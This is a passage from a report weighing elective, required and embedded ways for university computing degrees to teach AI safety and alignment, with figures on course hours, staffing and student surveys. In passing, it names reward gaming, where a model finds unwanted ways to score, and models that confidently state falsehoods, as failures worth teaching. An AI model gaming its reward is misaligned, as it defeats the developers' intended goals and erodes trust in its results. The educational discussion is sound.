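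We found no count of applicants or students for 2026, so we can't tell whether demand for the course rose. In *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education*, Geller (2026) reports that student interest in AI safety is "surging" and that classes and certificates are appearing across the United States. But he writes mainly about securing AI systems and the organizations that use them. A student who wants a job defending a company's network may have no interest in alignment, so the surge he describes can't replace a second year of Harvard application figures.

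## Elective, required or built into existing courses

The people who filled in Harvard's interest forms already wanted a safety course, but a department planning a degree also has to consider students who don't. It can offer an elective (as Toronto, Stanford and Harvard did), require a separate course, or add some safety material to a standard one such as introductory machine learning.

Suppose 300 students a year take a department's introductory machine learning course, and 30 of them would choose a safety elective. If each course has 24 one-hour lectures, the elective would teach 30 students about safety for 24 hours, while building two safety lectures into the introductory course would teach all 300 for two hours.

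| Option | Students reached | Hours of safety each | Total student-hours | Teaching assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elective | 30 | 24 | 720 | 2 |
| Required course | 300 | 24 | 7,200 | 17 |
| Embedded lectures | 300 | 2 | 600 | Those the course already has |

The last column assumes Harvard's ratio of 4 assistants to about 70 students. The elective and the embedded lectures provide similar amounts of teaching in total, but the elective gives 30 students a solid grounding, while the embedded lectures give 300 an introduction. Which is better depends partly on who prevents accidents. Teaching the 30 matters most if specialists prevent most accidents by inventing better training methods, but if prevention also depends on ordinary engineers noticing that a model could game its reward, teaching the other 270 matters a great deal.

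### What instructors have and haven't said

Research for this report found no statement from Grosse, Lamparth, Barak or Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, on whether universities should require safety teaching. Grosse, Lamparth and Barak taught electives, but that doesn't show what they think about a requirement. A requirement needs the agreement of many colleagues, so someone who believes every student should learn the material may still be able to offer only an elective.

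Rinberg comes closest to taking a position on whether to require a course. He wrote in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* that more universities should run a course like Harvard's, but he didn't say that it should be required.

People who teach computing ethics have argued more directly for building it into existing courses. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme brings guest lecturers into computer science courses to teach ethics. In *Beyond Embedding Ethics*, a column in Harvard's student newspaper, Wang (2023) reports that one of the programme's founders objected that standalone courses "send the message that ethics is something that you think about after" the real work. Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education*, drew on the Computing Research Association's discussions with 202 people involved in AI education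 and concluded that embedding ethics throughout the AI curriculum is essential. Both arguments are about ethics, and neither mentions a compulsory course on alignment.

### Electives and the students who choose them

A big advantage of an elective is that the students want to be there. Barak wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that students usually skip office hours or come with a technical question about homework, but in the safety course they often came to discuss the future of AI. He also had groups write their own rules for how a model should behave, and thought some of that discussion might inform his thinking about OpenAI's rules. The discussions might have been less useful if the course had been required.

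Electives are also the easiest to keep up to date. Xia, Li and Li (2024), in *Comparative Analysis Vision of Worldwide AI Courses*, point out that AI changes so quickly that it is hard to write a curriculum that stays current for long. One instructor can rewrite an elective between runs, as Lamparth and Barak both did. An elective needs only one willing teacher, but relying on one person also makes the course easy to lose.

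But a student who finds safety dull may still go on to train models that millions of people use.

Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, call AI safety education a "core competency" because generative AI has entered everyday work while its failures remain. The course they describe is a graduate elective at a private Japanese university, and they don't call for it to be required. These positions are compatible, since a university may only have room to teach an essential skill as an elective.

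Tan and colleagues began by comparing nine entries from universities and other providers, six international and three Japanese, in what they call an illustrative survey. The international university courses generally combined the basics of machine learning with safety concepts and some practice in evaluating systems. The Japanese ones concentrated more on ethics and general AI literacy. The individual ratings should be read with some care, because the survey credits Stanford's CS120 with required, substantive technical practice even though its students could submit a literature review or policy recommendations as their project.

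Their own course ran for seven weeks, in blocks of three and a half hours, with no programming. Groups chose a failure, such as a model that states falsehoods confidently, then planned how to test for it and how to reduce the risk. Thirty-five students enrolled and 19 answered an anonymous survey at the end. Sixteen said they had at least somewhat achieved the aim on ethics and safety reasoning, one was neutral and two said they had not achieved it at all.

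Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a voluntary survey may attract satisfied students. They did not test students before and after the course, and nobody graded the final reports blind. The 16 positive answers came from 84% of respondents but only 46% of the class, and a student can feel able to plan a good evaluation without being able to. The dissatisfied minority may be more useful evidence for anyone considering a requirement. Tan and colleagues attribute the dissatisfaction partly to some students arriving with very little knowledge of machine learning, and a compulsory course would probably bring in many more such students.

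### Making everyone take it

A required course is the only one of the three options that gives every graduate both breadth and depth. An elective leaves the choice to students, who can't easily judge the value of a subject they have never studied. Many of them will need it. Geller reports experts' warnings that young people entering a workforce full of AI models must understand how to manage AI risks.

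Many computing degrees don't require any AI, which makes it harder to require a course on AI safety. Cowit and colleagues describe a survey sent to 149 mostly large US computing departments. Of the 56 that replied, 60% did not require an AI course for their general computing degree in 2023–24. To require a safety course, such a department would have to require machine learning first or teach the basics within the safety course.

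Time is the next difficulty. CS2023 is a set of curriculum guidelines for computer science degrees from a joint task force led by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026) reports that it recommends 12 of 270 core hours for AI, or 4.4%. The 2013 edition recommended none. The 12 hours have to cover search, knowledge representation, machine learning, the field's fundamental issues, applications and societal impact. A required 24-hour safety course would take twice the core hours that the guidelines recommend for all of AI.

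That shows how unusual such a requirement would be, but it doesn't show that the present balance is right. The task force revises its guidelines only about once a decade, much more slowly than AI changes. Universities can also ignore them, and Muzny and colleagues found no record of any university applying them to its whole curriculum.

AI degrees have more room for a safety course. Muzny and colleagues analysed 66 US AI majors, adjusting each to a 120-credit degree, and found that they required an average of 18 credits in specific AI courses. A three-credit safety course would increase that by a sixth. But the whole major takes up from 30% to 89% of a student's degree, so some programmes could add a course easily while others would have to cut one.

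A required course also needs someone to teach it. In the survey that Cowit and colleagues describe, 95% of departments named a lack of available faculty as the main obstacle to offering more AI courses. Such a department would probably have to move people from ordinary machine learning courses to teach a compulsory safety course. The best reply is that a requirement gives a university a reason to hire, while an elective can depend on goodwill for years. This is plausible for a rich university, but Cowit and colleagues found the shortages worst at smaller and poorer ones.

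### Rinberg's doubt about undergraduates

Half of Rinberg's class at Harvard were undergraduates, so students' level can't be the only reason he doubts the course would have gone as well with undergraduates. His doubt is therefore a weaker argument against requiring safety teaching than it may seem, even though most required computing courses are for undergraduates.

Rinberg's reasons have more to do with how the course worked. It relied on students' motivation, put little emphasis on grades and only lightly enforced the reading. The project guidance was loose, and students had to give the staff the benefit of the doubt. Rinberg thought the students could cope with getting the grading criteria late because most of them could work out what the staff expected. A class of 300 people who hadn't chosen the subject would have much less patience with this.

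So Rinberg's judgment is good evidence against requiring that format, but much weaker evidence against requiring a course with problem sets, published criteria and an exam. He recommended enforcing the reading slightly more strictly, and thought a more settled structure might make the course less dependent on its staff's time and energy. The replication projects would suit a required course well because they are easy to grade.

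Part of his concern does apply to a required course. Open-ended research is difficult to grade even when students try hard, and supervising it for every student in a degree would be very difficult. A required course would probably have to leave out the original projects that made Harvard's seminar attractive.

### Ethics requirements are a different measure

Some AI degrees already require a course on the ethics of AI. Muzny and colleagues found this requirement in 25 of 66 majors (38%) and 21 of 87 minors (24%). By comparison, 77% of the majors required a machine learning course.

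These figures don't measure the share of degrees that teach alignment, because Muzny and colleagues sorted courses by type, and an AI ethics course may cover only fairness, privacy and employment. The University of Tokyo's "AI and Social Justice", which Tan and colleagues reviewed, covers subjects such as hiring, law enforcement and healthcare. Those subjects are important, but a student could do very well in the course without learning how RLHF works or how to test whether a model exploits its reward.

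The study could also undercount alignment teaching, because a machine learning course that spends a week on RLHF and its failures would count only as machine learning. No count was found of degrees that require alignment teaching.

Most computing students are not in AI majors. The researchers found only 73 such majors at 569 institutions, so anyone who wants to reach future practitioners also has to consider ordinary computer science degrees.

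### Two lectures out of 24

Embedding safety in existing courses avoids the need for a new one, and it can present safety as part of building a system well. Grosse's later teaching is a small test of how readily instructors do this. In winter 2025, a year after his alignment elective, CSC2547, he taught one of three sections of CSC413, on neural networks. He told those students that his work focused on deep learning and AI alignment, so he seems likely to bring alignment into a standard course.

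The 2025 outline for the University of Toronto's *CSC413/2516* lists 12 weekly topics, none with "safety" or "alignment" in its title. Week 6 combines interpretability with large-scale generative models, week 9 is on large language models and week 11 is on deep reinforcement learning. Week 12 is marked "TBD", and no record was found of what it covered. Unless that week was on safety, the course had no week devoted to it. Students may still have heard about safety, since the language model lecture may well have covered RLHF.

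Grosse also couldn't change the course alone, because he taught it with Alice Gao and the doctoral student Nikita Dhawan. Their slides could differ slightly but had to match on the core content that would appear in tests. If a new safety lecture had been on the exam, Gao and Dhawan would have had to teach it too. The table above omits this drawback of embedding, which may need no new staff but does require existing staff to learn new material. It is unknown whether Grosse wanted such a lecture.

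Two lectures on safety take about 8% of a 24-lecture course. CSC413 is about this size, with 12 weeks of two-hour lectures, so the instructors would have to free one week. If they cut convolutional networks, students would lose a standard tool for working with images. Cutting graph neural networks from week 10 would probably do less harm, but would free only part of a week.

Safety material could displace less than 8% of the course, because some of it explains what the course has to teach anyway. Students can't understand how developers train chatbots without learning how human choices become a reward score, and the Bradley–Terry model from the Stanford section relates the two in one equation. An instructor could then spend 20 minutes on what the score leaves out. In the reinforcement learning week, the worked example could be a system that finds an unwanted way to score points.

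This also helps keep material from going out of date. Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952, and it will probably stay relevant longer than any particular jailbreak. Slow-changing ideas belong in the standard course, and this year's attacks and defences fit better in an elective.

The main weakness of building alignment into existing courses is a lack of depth. Two hours might be enough to explain why a reward can fail, but not to survey the proposed remedies or properly debate their limits. Homework could add a little time. A small version of Harvard's emergent misalignment assignment would fit in a course on neural networks, and at Harvard's limit of $40 a student, computing for 300 students would cost at most $12,000.

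Departments could also spread the material more thinly. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) describes a "breadcrumb" strategy, proposed by workshop attendees, in which instructors would add small exercises on ethics and responsible AI to the assignments, exams or projects of many courses over four years. Later exercises would build on earlier ones, and no course would have to give up a whole week. But each instructor might assume that somebody else has covered the difficult part, so a department would need someone to keep track of the sequence.

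### What embedded ethics teaching has achieved

We found no measured results for embedded alignment modules, so the nearest evidence comes from embedded ethics modules. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports that in every Harvard pilot course, over 80% of students agreed that the sessions were interesting. In all but two classes, more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later computer science courses. Faculty found the burden modest.

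Five years later, Wang heard a less favorable account from students. Swati Goel had skipped a module in a theoretical computer science course because nobody graded the assignment, and she said many classmates did the same. Conan Lu wrote an essay for a programming course, but nobody graded it. Wang interviewed only a few people for an opinion column, so these accounts can't show how common the problem was, but they do show how much of a class can skip a module even when it is built into the course. Instructors can't assume that students in an embedded module will be as motivated as Harvard's safety students, so the module probably needs a question on the exam.

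Matt Kopec, who directed Harvard's embedding programme, told Wang that it depended on computer science professors who had limited time. The modular design let a small team cover many courses. But Kopec also saw a place for separate interdisciplinary courses. He said that creating one faculty post in computer science and another in philosophy to teach them would solve many of the problems.

Toronto has studied the effects more systematically. The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* summarizes three studies by Diane Horton and colleagues. In 2022 they reported that two modules in an early programming course significantly increased students' interest in ethics and their confidence in identifying and raising ethical issues. In 2023 they found that a modest number of modules spread over a degree might be enough to sustain those attitudes, and that more were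 not necessarily better. In 2024 they suggested that modules could also help students recognize and handle ethical problems at work, but said this needed further research.

Northeastern University also reported positive results from its embedded modules on values. But *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) warns that the approach had become popular faster than evidence for it had accumulated.

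These results suggest that a short session inside a technical course can interest students who didn't sign up for it, and the 2023 finding is encouraging for departments that can spare only a few hours. The results are weaker evidence about technical skill. A student may become more confident about raising an ethical concern, which is useful, without getting better at finding the flaw in a reward function. In safety work, confidence without competence could even do harm if it leads an engineer to trust a weak test.

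A department could measure the skill directly by giving the safety lectures to only some sections of a large machine learning course, then asking all students on the final exam to predict how a model might exploit an unfamiliar reward. A short test at the start of the course would help separate the effect of the lectures from differences between the sections. A follow-up test a year later would show whether students had retained anything from the two hours of lectures.
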